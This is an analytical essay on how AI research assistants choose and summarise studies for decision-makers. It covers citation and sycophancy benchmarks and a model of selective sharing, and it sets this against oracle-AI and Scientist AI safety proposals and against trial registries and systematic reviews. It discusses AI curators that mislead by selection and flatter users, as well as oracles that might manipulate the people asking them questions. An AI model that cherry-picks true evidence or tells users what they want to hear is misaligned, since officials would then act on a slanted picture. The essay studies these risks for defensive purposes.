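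The evidence on whether models favour recent papers is mixed. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes large experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models favoured recent papers, prestigious journals and short titles. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that models cited older papers than human authors did. In five of six models, the gap was widest when the text cited a paper for contrast rather than for support or background. GPT-5.1's contrasting citations were on average 2.8 years older than the humans', and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were 3.1 years older. If AI research assistants behave the same way, they are most likely to overlook recent studies that contradict established findings.

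All of these tests look for accidental skew. They can't detect selection that serves a goal, because no one in them wanted a particular conclusion.

### Whether the sources support the claims

Many more tests check whether a cited source supports the sentence that cites it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models research questions from a set of 130 and had another model check each citation in the models' reports. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at 77%, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 54%.

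Onweller and colleagues let two models use between 2 and 150 tool calls, which are separate actions such as running a search or opening a page. As the number of calls rose, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, an average drop of 42 percentage points (written as 42% in the paper). They suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many passages to keep track of.

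The scoring is strict. A citation at the end of a passage counts as the source for every uncited sentence before it, including any that were the model's own comment. A claim also fails if the checker is unsure. These rules probably make the percentages too low, but they applied at every search depth, so they are less likely to explain why the percentages fell.

Other tests give quite different figures. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) found that Perplexity's deep research tool cited its sources more accurately than OpenAI's or Google's. In *DeepTRACE*, 97.5% of Perplexity's relevant statements had no support in any source it listed, compared with 12.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Part of the reason may be that *DeepTRACE* counts statements without a citation, and Perplexity gave only one citation for every five statements. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep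 Research Agents* (2026) describes a test on 100 tasks taken from real use, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

An official should care about unsupported claims, but the curator who sent the five discouraging studies from the library would get full marks on these tests, because every study exists and the curator reports each one accurately. As systems get better at citing accurately, their scores will rise whether or not their choice of studies improves.

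### When the question leans one way

Users often ask questions that assume an answer. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 168 such questions to nine public search and research tools in August 2025. They took the topics from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates. One question was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They called an answer one-sided if it lacked statements either for or against the position in the question.

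Among the deep research tools, the share of one-sided answers to the debate questions ran from 55% for GPT-5 to 95% for Microsoft's Copilot. A single sentence from the other side was enough to keep an answer from being counted as one-sided. GPT-5 left out one side this often even though its reports averaged about 140 statements across all the questions in the study. The tools did hedge, and no more than a fifth of any tool's answers were both one-sided and very confident.

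Not all of these answers were necessarily bad. Someone who asks why a thing is true has asked for reasons on one side, and on some topics the evidence is one-sided. Giving both sides equal space can also mislead, as in the model of a balanced journalist. An example in the paper's appendix is a better sign of a problem. GPT-5 received both a "pro" and a "con" version of the same debate question and gave a one-sided answer to each, and at most one of those answers can have reflected the balance of the evidence.

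Tests of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user, support the same conclusion. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) put 42,000 factual questions to 14 models, with or without a user's opinion attached. The opinion could sway all 14 models, regardless of their size. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. The median rate of sycophancy was 50% when the user asked directly and 79% when the user argued.

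These tests measure what the models concluded, but a model can agree with its user without changing which studies it cites. Di Febo and colleagues came closer to testing the choice of studies. They tried four wordings of each question and found that wording had no significant effect on the share of relevant articles. However, two lists can be equally relevant while favouring opposite conclusions. None of their published examples took a clear side, either, and the most leading one asked about the "clinical benefit" of the treatment.

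In a direct test, testers could give a system the twenty-study library, ask "Why does this treatment work?" in some runs and "Why doesn't this treatment work?" in others, and record which five studies it cites. If the system otherwise chose at random, and the change in wording led it to replace just one typical discouraging study with a typical encouraging one, only about fifteen runs of each wording would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The test would also show whether selection follows the user's apparent wishes, since accidental skew would be the same for both questions.

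### What summaries leave out

Once a system has chosen its studies, it can still drop the conditions under which their findings hold. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of these things:

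- It described a whole category without saying how many members it applied to, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It used the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people in the study.
- It recommended an action.

One abstract concluded that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo "through 26 weeks" in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar in this group, and left out the time limit, the doses and the lack of effect on body mass index.

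Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one, for the recent models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested with all three prompts.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
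| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy had the opposite effect on every model here except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to do so, but they didn't test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, helped. At the lowest setting, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at a typical one.

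The paper's most quoted result is that models were nearly five times as likely as human experts to generalise broadly. This is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. For LLaMA 3.3, the paper gives an odds ratio of 39, but the model's medical summaries contained broad conclusions only about four and a half times as often as the abstracts did. The comparison with experts also left out the Claude models, which generalised least. The experts were writing for other doctors, and press officers might have generalised at least as often as the models did.

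The result for Claude gives only limited reassurance. With the plain request, 40% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's medical summaries had a broad conclusion, twice the rate in the abstracts and almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 41%. The paper reports that the difference from the abstracts was significant for ChatGPT-4.5 but not for Claude 3.7, but the two results fall just on either side of the usual cut-off for significance.

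Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were true. Changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" is often harmless, and a large trial may justify it. Their figures measure how often summaries made broader claims than the originals, so they are an upper limit on how often readers would have been misled in this way.

The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat on later ones. *Generics in science communication* offers a possible explanation for the pattern. Language models in that study rated broad scientific statements higher than laypeople or scientists did, so the models may use such statements because they overrate them. These ratings don't show how often current systems overgeneralise.

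Newer models seem to make fewer plain errors. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models with questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false or distorted statements in 75 answers, while smaller models made a few. But the larger models left out more, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the most. An official who judged these systems only by their errors would have chosen the ones that omitted more. The models also tended to omit the same information, so asking several of them would not have recovered much of it.

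A summary's omissions depend partly on how much of the paper the system could read. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. The study covers one model and one publisher. If the result holds more widely, paywalls skew the evidence in two ways, because systems cite fewer paywalled papers and overstate the findings of those they do cite.

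Spitale and Germani argue that no summary has the right length for every reader. In their account, the value of a summary is

value = recovery × usability / cost

where recovery is how much of the original a reader can reconstruct, and cost is the attention that reading takes. Usability stays near 1 as the text gets shorter, then collapses once the conditions that make the claim valid have gone. Where this happens depends on the question. "The drug lowered blood sugar" is enough for someone deciding whether to open the paper, but not for someone deciding whether to pay for the drug for five years.

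Spitale and Germani raise the objection that many people would otherwise read nothing, and even an overstated summary may be better than that. They also cite a study in which ten physicians judged the best models' clinical summaries to be as good as experts' 45% of the time and better 36% of the time, but reply that those physicians already knew the background. They worry most that someone will write a summary for one purpose and someone else will use it for another. A test that compares each summary with its source can't detect this, but they admit that nobody has yet traced a machine-made summary to see whether it happens.

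### When someone tells the system which side to favour

A company could instruct its research assistant to favour its product without saying anything false. There seems to be no published test of how models respond to such an instruction when the testers know every study the models could have used. Models were told to take a side in the persuasion trials with human readers, but the accuracy checks did not cover what the models left out.

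The library would suit this test well. The model would choose five of the twenty studies for an official, and the testers would tell it in some runs that it worked for the treatment's maker and in others that it worked for a rival. Very few runs would be needed to detect obvious selection, because a model that chose at random would pick exactly the five discouraging studies only about once in 15,500 attempts. The library's studies differ only in their results, so no other difference between them could justify such a choice.

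The testers would need to run the model with each sponsor and with none. If a model sent the rival's official mostly discouraging studies, those studies might just have come first in the file. But if it sent the maker's official the encouraging ones from the same file, the sponsor must have made the difference. The runs without a sponsor would show how far each instruction moved the model from its usual choice. A model might also refuse, or add a note that it had left studies out. The testers should count these responses separately, because a reader who sees such a note knows that the selection is incomplete.

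Tests should also count the studies themselves instead of asking another model whether the summary is fair. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave AI judges a claim, the evidence on it and four possible verdicts. One verdict, "conflicting", explicitly covered claims that are literally true but leave out context that would change the impression they give. The judges chose the verdicts that take neither side too rarely, even though the instructions described cherry-picking and the judges had the evidence. A judge that sees only the finished summary, with no list of the studies it could have included, has even less information.

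## What the findings imply for an AI that curates research for decision-makers

An AI research assistant could pass every test of its accuracy and still lead officials to the wrong decision. The argument has four steps:

1. A fact-check looks at one statement at a time. It can rule out a false statement, but it has no bearing on which true statements the system includes.
2. The literature is much longer than any summary of it, so a great many different summaries would pass.
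3. Officials who read different summaries can end up with opposite beliefs.
4. Officials act on what they believe, so the choice of summary can decide what they do.

A system that only supplies true information can therefore still steer decisions, which here means changing what officials do by choosing what they read.

The third step is the easiest to dispute, because a sophisticated reader who knew how the system chose its studies could correct for much of the slant. But many people in the experiments did not correct for selection, even when they knew the rule. The conclusion is also only that this can happen, and how often it does depends on how much choice the system has and what determines that choice.

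### How much freedom a curator has

A curator can pick five studies from the twenty-study library in 15,504 ways. That is about 14 bits of choice, equivalent to about 14 yes-or-no choices. Every selection contains only genuine studies.

Much of this freedom makes no difference to a naive official, whose credence depends only on the total number of successes. Five studies from the library can have a combined total of 18 to 37 successes, so the official can end up with only twenty different credences. The table groups these credences for an official who started at 50%.

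| Credence after reading the five studies | Number of selections | Share of all selections |
|---|---|---|
| 6% to 23% | 592 | 4% |
| 31% or 40% | 1,738 | 11% |
| 50% | 1,497 | 10% |
| 60% to 77% | 5,993 | 39% |
| 83% to 99% | 5,684 | 37% |

A curator that picked at random would leave the official leaning toward the wrong conclusion about 15% of the time, because 2,330 of the possible selections have that effect. A curator trying to mislead the official could do so every time by choosing any one of them.

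The curator has less power over an official who already knows something. Suppose the official will refuse to pay for the treatment only if their credence falls below 50%. If they start at 75%, 592 selections would make them refuse, compared with only 16 if they start at 90% and none at 95%. Prior knowledge therefore protects against selective sharing, but people tend to ask for a summary when they have little of it.

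Real literatures offer far more choice. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to pick ten papers from a thousand, so specifying one selection takes about 78 bits, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no decision.

### How an AI curator resembles the propagandist

Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selective sharing is most effective when the problem is hard, the studies are small, many scientists are working on it and policymakers hear from few of them. An AI curator could easily face all four conditions.

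The first similarity is the size of the literature. A curator that can share only five studies can find more extreme ones in a larger library. If the library held a thousand ten-patient studies, the five lowest would typically have one or two successes each. They would lower a naive official's confidence in the treatment from 50% to below 0.1%, compared with 6% for the library of twenty. Results that extreme might make the official suspicious, but a larger library also contains many more sets of studies that are discouraging without looking unusual.

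An official who uses an AI assistant probably consults few other sources, since the point of using it is to save time. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that people may become dependent on a system that answers their questions. In the network model, this would reduce the number of scientists a policymaker hears from. If an official still heard directly about ten studies out of a thousand, or 1% of the field, the threshold formula implies that studies would need about 300 patients each before those ten could outweigh a curator who passed on every discouraging result. This assumes a success rate of 55% and counts each study once.

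Many studies are much smaller than that, partly because scientists who have to publish often on limited funds have a strong incentive to run small ones, as Weatherall and colleagues point out. They think this is less worrying when no propagandist is involved, because a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can expose the misleading ones.

One system can also serve many officials at once, just as the propagandist reaches every policymaker. Suppose a hundred officials in different agencies must decide on the treatment, and all start at 50%. If each received a separate random set of five studies, about 75 would lean towards the treatment, 15 would lean against it and 10 would stay undecided. Their disagreement would give them a reason to compare the studies they had read. If all hundred read the same summary of five random studies, there would be a 15% chance that all of them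 leaned the wrong way. The average number of misled officials is the same in both cases, but in the second case nobody has seen anything that could reveal the mistake. Current chat tools often cite different papers for the same prompt, and that inconsistency would help here.

### Where the resemblance ends

The propagandist in the model exploits the fact that policymakers can't read everything. An AI system might be able to read everything and report the pooled result. "Across all twenty studies, the treatment succeeded in 110 of 200 patients" is shorter than a description of any five of them, and it raises the official's confidence in the treatment from 50% to 98%. Receiving that report would be like hearing from every scientist in the network model.

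Current systems are some way from this, since those researchers have tested usually found fewer than half of the studies on an expert's list. Pooling also involves selection, because somebody has to decide which studies to include. In a field of a thousand ten-patient studies with a true success rate of 55%, about 262 studies would be misleading. A pooled analysis of only those studies would show a success rate of about 35% among 2,620 patients, even though every figure in it would be correct. Still, an official can read a rule for including studies and object to it, which is easier than judging a list of five papers. But pooling can't correct a mistake that all the studies share, as the trials of heartbeat drugs showed.

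The propagandist also always favors the same conclusion, whereas an AI system may have no preference. A curator that chose research at random would leave officials too uncertain, but they would be about five times as likely to lean the right way as the wrong way.

Officials can also question an AI system, whereas the doctors who received the tobacco booklet in 1954 could not question the booklet. An official who kept asking for five more studies would have seen the whole library after four answers. One who asked for the strongest evidence against the treatment, and then for the strongest evidence in its favour, would end at 88%, the same as with two rival curators. This only works if the system answers both questions equally well. If the same preference shaped both answers, the official would get a second slanted selection and might be more confident because they had asked.

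### The case for AI that only gives information

An oracle AI is a system that only answers questions. Researchers were debating whether such systems are safer long before AI could summarise medical literature. According to Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Oracle AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was apparently the first to suggest the idea as a way of making advanced AI safe. He discussed it again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

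In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related case for "tool" AI. His example, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it tries to maximise. An agent would work out a good route and then drive it, whereas Google Maps displays the route and the driver decides whether to follow it.

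Limiting a curator to writing summaries is an advantage, because officials can reject its bad recommendations and it can't approve a treatment itself. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes oracles as "strictly safer than general AIs", though it also says they are not particularly safe.

A research curator is harder to check than a navigation app. A driver can look at the road, try another app and find out within the hour whether the directions were good, but an official seldom gets feedback that quickly. The official still makes the decision, but bases it on the research the curator supplied.

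Early warnings about oracles mostly concerned systems with their own goals. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), found that even an AI restricted to answering questions presents considerable challenges. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* notes that people are still vulnerable to traps and social engineering. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or push the world towards a more predictable state.

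Selective sharing makes warnings about scheming AI oracles more plausible, because such a system could influence its users without ever giving a false answer. A curator can also mislead people without having a goal, so even someone who rejects those warnings has good reason to ask how a research assistant picks its studies.

### Scientist AI and questions with one right answer

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed recent proposal for an information-only system. In this account, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act. The paper's proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and would act only by estimating probabilities. People could use it for research, or to check whether another AI's planned actions were likely to cause harm.

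Bengio and colleagues recognise that a system's freedom to choose among correct answers is a risk. They want every question to have a single correct probability, because "multiple equally correct answers could let hidden agentic processes manipulate outcomes". In their main example, a question assumes something impossible, so every probability would satisfy the training objective and the system could give any of them. They also discuss self-fulfilling predictions, where several forecasts would each come true if people heard them.

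An AI that selects studies has the same freedom even when the question is ordinary. If someone starts from 50% and asks how likely the treatment is to have the higher success rate, the library supports one answer, about 98%. But a request for five studies on the treatment has 15,504 correct answers. Requiring a unique answer would therefore protect an official who asked for a probability, but not one who asked for a reading list.

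Officials usually want reasons as well as a number. In the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI would explain its answers with summaries that users could question in more depth. The latest version has a component called the Explainer, which proposes statements relevant to the question, and the system can show these alongside its estimate. The choice of statements could still be slanted, but the estimate would make some slants easier to spot. An official who read five discouraging studies next to a 98% estimate in the treatment's favour would want to know why they didn't match, but would notice nothing wrong if the five studies had been selected to favour the treatment.

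In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe that latest version and give a more formal argument for its safety. They call a system honest if its answers are calibrated and don't depend on the effects they will have. To achieve this, they would make its training "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards an answer for what happens after someone hears it.

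Their design would also treat most documents as evidence of what somebody said. It would record that certain authors reported a benefit and separately estimate whether the benefit was real. This is close to how a sophisticated reader treats a curator. In principle, a system that knew a company had run seven trials and published two could take the five unpublished trials into account.

The safety argument requires that nobody has selected the training data to mislead, and it does not cover people who deliberately misuse an honest system. If companies had withheld a drug's unfavourable trials and left no trace of them, the system could give the right answer for the evidence it had and still be wrong about the drug.

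The argument concerns harms that would take many coordinated errors, which an honest system is very unlikely to make by accident. It also does not cover honest mistakes, though a single one could do widespread harm if a thousand offices relied on the same poorly chosen summary.

Officials can't use Scientist AI yet because it is still a design. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the document-labelling system but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. *AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI as part of a larger arrangement that would also include independent verification and operational controls.

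### Does selection need a goal to do harm?

A defender of information-only systems could argue that selection is harmless unless the system chooses studies for their effect on the reader. This is partly right, because a curator without that goal would be unlikely to find the worst of the 15,504 selections and would have no reason to change tactics when officials became suspicious.

A system can mislead readers even if it doesn't choose studies for their effect on readers, as a search would if it happened to rank the discouraging studies first. Choosing studies for their effect can also help the reader. Of the 15,504 possible selections of five studies, 55 would give a naive official a credence of 98%, which is what the whole library supports. A curator who wanted the official to reach the right conclusion might choose one of these, much as textbook writers choose clear examples for students.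 But all 55 have 35 successes among 50 patients, so the official would think the treatment worked 70% of the time instead of 55%. A typical random selection would give roughly the right success rate but leave the official much less sure. No selection of five can give a naive reader both the right credence and the right rate.

A selection of studies has the same effect on a reader whatever the reason for choosing it. But the reason helps predict how often the system will mislead people, in which direction, and whether anyone could find out. A slant in the selection can have at least three origins.

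An AI curator can skew its selection without pursuing a goal, for example by favoring free articles or famous papers. This preference may help readers on some topics and mislead them on others. It won't change to avoid a test, so testers who find it have a good chance of correcting it. It can still affect a very large number of people if they all use the same search system.

An operator can skew what an AI curator shares. A drug company, for example, could offer doctors a free research assistant and instruct it to put studies that favour the company's drugs first. The model would need no goal of its own, because the company would supply one. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that people can misuse even a safe oracle, and the 2025 Scientist AI proposal gives tailored election propaganda as an example of such misuse.

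An honest predictor would not prevent this on its own. In the 2026 design, separate code determines how the predictor's answers are used, and it may take the consequences of those answers into account only through explicit criteria that people can audit. One criterion could be to leave the reader as confident as the full evidence warrants, but a sponsor could instead rank studies by how much they helped sales. An auditor could find that rule in the code, but it would not be visible to a doctor who read only the summaries.

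**Selection that training rewarded.** Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Bengio and colleagues object to this method because it rewards answers for their effect on the people judging them.

The library shows how this could produce a slant that nobody intended. Suppose a system writes ten summaries, each covering five studies picked at random, and a rater who doubts the treatment approves the most discouraging one, perhaps sincerely believing it to be the most accurate. An undecided official who read that summary would lean the wrong way about 80% of the time, compared with 15% for a single random summary, and would typically end at about 31%. If training rewarded summaries like that one, the system would become more likely to choose discouraging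 studies.

The same thing could happen with rewards other than ratings. Mohseni and colleagues observe that social media companies have a financial reason to maximise engagement, which is at best unrelated to whether people form accurate beliefs. A company that rewarded a research assistant in training when customers kept using it would have a similar problem if customers preferred summaries that agreed with them. An assistant rewarded when officials approved a purchase could learn to select whatever studies led to approval.

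Readers' reactions can shape which studies a trained system picks even if the system doesn't predict those reactions. When it picks five studies, it may only be following a learned tendency to choose certain kinds of study, but it has that tendency because of how earlier readers reacted. This complicates the reply that selection is harmless unless the system chooses studies by their effect on the reader.

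It isn't known whether current systems have learned to select studies in this way, because the tests of sycophancy recorded only the models' conclusions. Learned selection would also be harder for an auditor to detect than an operator's instruction, because there may be no written rule and no person who meant to favour one side.

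## Safeguards for curated evidence and how well they work

Medical researchers have worked for decades on ways to stop people from selecting evidence by its results. Most of these safeguards would also help against a slanted AI curator, though a determined curator can get around any of them.

### Larger studies and more scientists

Policymakers in the network model were harder to mislead when they heard from more scientists and when studies were larger. Weatherall and colleagues therefore argue that scientists should get more credit for one large study with a null result than for many small studies with surprising results, and that funders should pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones. Alternatively, scientists could combine their small studies before publishing them, which would make it harder for a propagandist to share a misleading result on its own.

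*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* compared 120 very large medical trials with smaller ones. Their results agreed on average, but the very large trials tended to be less favourable than the smaller trials that came before them. Only 33 of the 120 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. A doctor who relied on the earlier, smaller trials would therefore often have been too optimistic, even if no curator had selected which trials the doctor saw. But most medical questions have no trial this large.

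A curator can also break up a large trial if the researchers report results for subgroups. Suppose a trial gives 200 patients a treatment that works 55% of the time, and reports results for ten subgroups of twenty patients. By chance, two or three of these subgroups will typically have fewer than ten successes, and a curator could accurately quote just those.

Hearing from more scientists helps only if the curator doesn't choose them. If a company has twenty scientists to choose from and invites the five with discouraging results to brief an official, the official is no better off than with five discouraging papers. The official could avoid this by drawing names at random from a list of everyone who has studied the treatment. Some scientists might decline, because universities judge them on their research output and, as Weatherall and colleagues note, popularising their work can harm their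 reputations.

### Registering trials before they start

A trial registry is a public list where researchers are supposed to record a trial before they have any results. A 1997 law created the American one, ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers state a trial's purpose, design and main outcome. Readers can then count the trials that never reported results and correct for much of the selection. Registration also stops researchers from measuring ten outcomes and later presenting the one that improved as the main outcome.

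*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large heart trials from before and after registration became standard. The trials tested drugs or supplements and were funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, while all 25 later trials had. Among the earlier trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the later ones.

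Researchers' freedom to choose which outcome to report as the main one could explain a gap this large. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If researchers had been able to present those benefits as their main results, about half of the later trials would have looked positive, close to the earlier rate. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not state a main outcome.

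However, all of the later trials in this sample were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin found that about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, so tougher comparisons are an unlikely cause. Industry support is also an unlikely cause, because 23 of the 25 later trials had it, and such support should have favoured positive results. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

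The trials also began to measure different things, but this can't explain most of the fall. By a rough count from the paper's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a main outcome such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with four of the 25 later ones. A drug can improve these measures without helping anyone live longer. Among trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, seven of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

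Null results can also become more common for reasons unrelated to registration. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials in four leading medical journals. The main result was non-significant in three of the five trials from 2010 to 2015 and in nine of the twelve from 2021 to 2025. Between those periods, the share of trials with at least 700 patients rose from 20% to 83%. Five trials are too few to establish a trend, but if null results did become more common, larger trials are a likelier cause than registration, which major journals had begun to require years earlier.

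Kaplan and Irvin's result mainly concerns switched outcomes, because they deliberately chose a kind of trial that researchers nearly always publish. Registration also exposes hidden trials, but readers learn what those trials found only if sponsors post the results. A 2007 US law requires many sponsors to do so within a year of a trial's primary completion date. In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack posted results, according to the National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reports that the FDA had found no posted results for 29.6% of the trials likely to be covered by the requirement.

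The FDA can fine sponsors up to $10,000 a day for failing to report trial results, but as of April 2026 it had never collected such a fine, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. Its formal warnings seem to work. One company posted its results only after the agency threatened it with fines in 2021, and another did so within 30 days of a warning in 2022. The agency sent further letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). In Europe, sponsors posted only 48% of results within the legal deadline (Pkhakadze 2026, *Key Finding*). The European figure counts late results as failures and the American evidence doesn't, so comparing them can't show which system works better.

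Registration helps careful readers even when many sponsors fail to report results as required. Suppose a registry lists 100 trials of a drug, of which 50 reported a benefit, 20 reported no benefit and 30 reported no results. A reader who sees only the reported trials would conclude that 71% were positive. Checking the registry would show that the true share is between 50% and 80%, and the reader could then ask the sponsors for the missing results.

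The law doesn't cover early safety trials (phase 1). Registration also can't prevent selective sharing, because a curator can leave out a trial that its sponsor registered on time and reported in full.

### Choosing studies by a rule fixed in advance

A systematic review limits the curator's freedom by fixing the selection rule before anyone applies it. In a joint statement for four organisations that publish such reviews, Flemyng (2025) describes them as using "systematic, replicable methods to evaluate all available evidence on a specific question". The usual procedure is as follows:

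1. The reviewers publish a protocol, which states the question and the criteria for including studies.
2. They search several databases and record their search terms.
3. They check every study they find against the criteria, ideally with two people working separately.
4. They report how many studies they excluded and why.

Kaplan and Irvin's paper gives an example of such a record. They looked for the main results of 84 trials and excluded ten whose results were unpublished and 25 that didn't meet the criteria. The remaining 49 grants produced the 55 trials in the comparison. A reader who suspected a slant would know how many trials were missing and where to start checking.

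Reviewers have to write the protocol first because even a respectable criterion can change the answer. Suppose a criterion unrelated to the results, such as the country where researchers ran the study, would exclude a random half of the twenty-study library. The remaining ten studies would have only about a 5% chance of favouring the wrong conclusion. But a reviewer who could try twenty such criteria would have roughly a 60% chance of finding at least one that produced that conclusion, and could then defend that criterion without mentioning the other nineteen.

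A protocol doesn't fully prevent selective sharing, since someone who already knows the literature can choose the selection criteria with the results in mind. A list of excluded studies also helps, because a sceptical reader can add them back and see whether the conclusion changes.

Many systematic reviews end with a meta-analysis. The simplest version is a weighted average of the results:

pooled result = sum of (weight × result) / sum of weights

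The weight of each study is 1 divided by the variance of its result, so larger studies usually count for more. The twenty studies in the library are all the same size, and their pooled success rate is 55%. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 62%, which includes 50%, so many readers would call the evidence inconclusive. The official who read the whole library reached a credence of 98% only because they considered just two possible success rates, 45% and 55%.

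Pooling only the five most discouraging studies would give a success rate of 36%, with an interval of 23% to 49%. The interval excludes 50%, so the slanted selection would look more conclusive than the whole library. Pooling therefore protects readers only if it follows an honest search for studies.

The other weakness of systematic reviews is that they are slow. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* notes that one often takes years, so an official who must decide this month may have only a quick summary.

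### Estimating what the missing studies found

Statisticians have developed methods to correct a pooled result for missing studies. Trim and fill assumes that a plot of results against study size should be symmetrical, and adds imaginary studies until it is. Selection models estimate how much more likely a study is to appear if its result is favourable, and correct for that.

A simple example shows how the second method can mislead if the analyst misjudges the share of unfavourable studies that appeared. Suppose there are 100 studies, 40 of them unfavourable, and readers can see all 60 favourable ones but only ten of the others. An analyst who knew that a quarter of the unfavourable studies had appeared could count each one four times and recover the correct total of 40. An analyst who wrongly assumed that half had appeared would estimate that unfavourable studies made up 25% of the total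 instead of 40%. Assuming that one in eight had appeared would give an estimate of 57%.

Real selection models estimate this fraction from the pattern of visible results, which requires an assumption about what an unselected set would look like. That assumption may be wrong. For example, small trials may show larger benefits because they enrolled sicker patients, and a correction could then remove a real difference. The visible results may also show no sign of selection. In the twenty-study library, all the studies are the same size, so a plot of results against size couldn't show the contrast between small and large studies that usually suggests some are missing.

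The method can't recover anything if no unfavourable studies are visible, because multiplying zero by four gives zero. An official who sees only studies with fewer than five successes, and doesn't know how many others exist, faces the same problem in reverse. At best, a correction removes the official's false belief but doesn't show them what is true.

Corrections are therefore most useful for showing how much the missing studies could change the conclusion. If a treatment still looks good after an analyst assumes companies hid most of the failures, the official can be more confident in it. Otherwise, looking for the missing trials in a registry is better than guessing their results.

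### Guidance on AI in evidence reviews

The joint statement that Flemyng led in 2025 sets out when reviewers may use AI at Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care, and at three similar bodies: the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Reviewers may use AI if they can show that it won't make the review less rigorous, but they remain responsible for the result. They must disclose any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", such as whether a study meets the criteria. The statement's template for the protocol covers the tool's name, version, purpose, known limitations and the evidence that it works.

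The statement also asks developers to publish their tests and any known biases. It gives the example of a tool trained or tested only on open-access papers. Asking about this is sensible, since AI systems seem to favour free articles when they cite research.

More detailed guidance followed in March 2026. According to Cochrane, it sorts tools into five categories, from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use". AI agents that run their own searches are acceptable for exploring a topic but not for formal evidence retrieval. In their slides on the guidance, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair make the general point that "Summarisation is not synthesis".

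Much of the guidance relies on people checking what the AI produces. For some tasks, a person has to read the entire output and correct it. This should catch invented figures and misreported results, but it can't show which studies a summary left out. To catch omissions, reviewers have to compare the tool's selection with a list from another source. The guidance requires this kind of test for some uses, such as screening studies, but Thomas and Hair acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on how well a tool must perform to pass.

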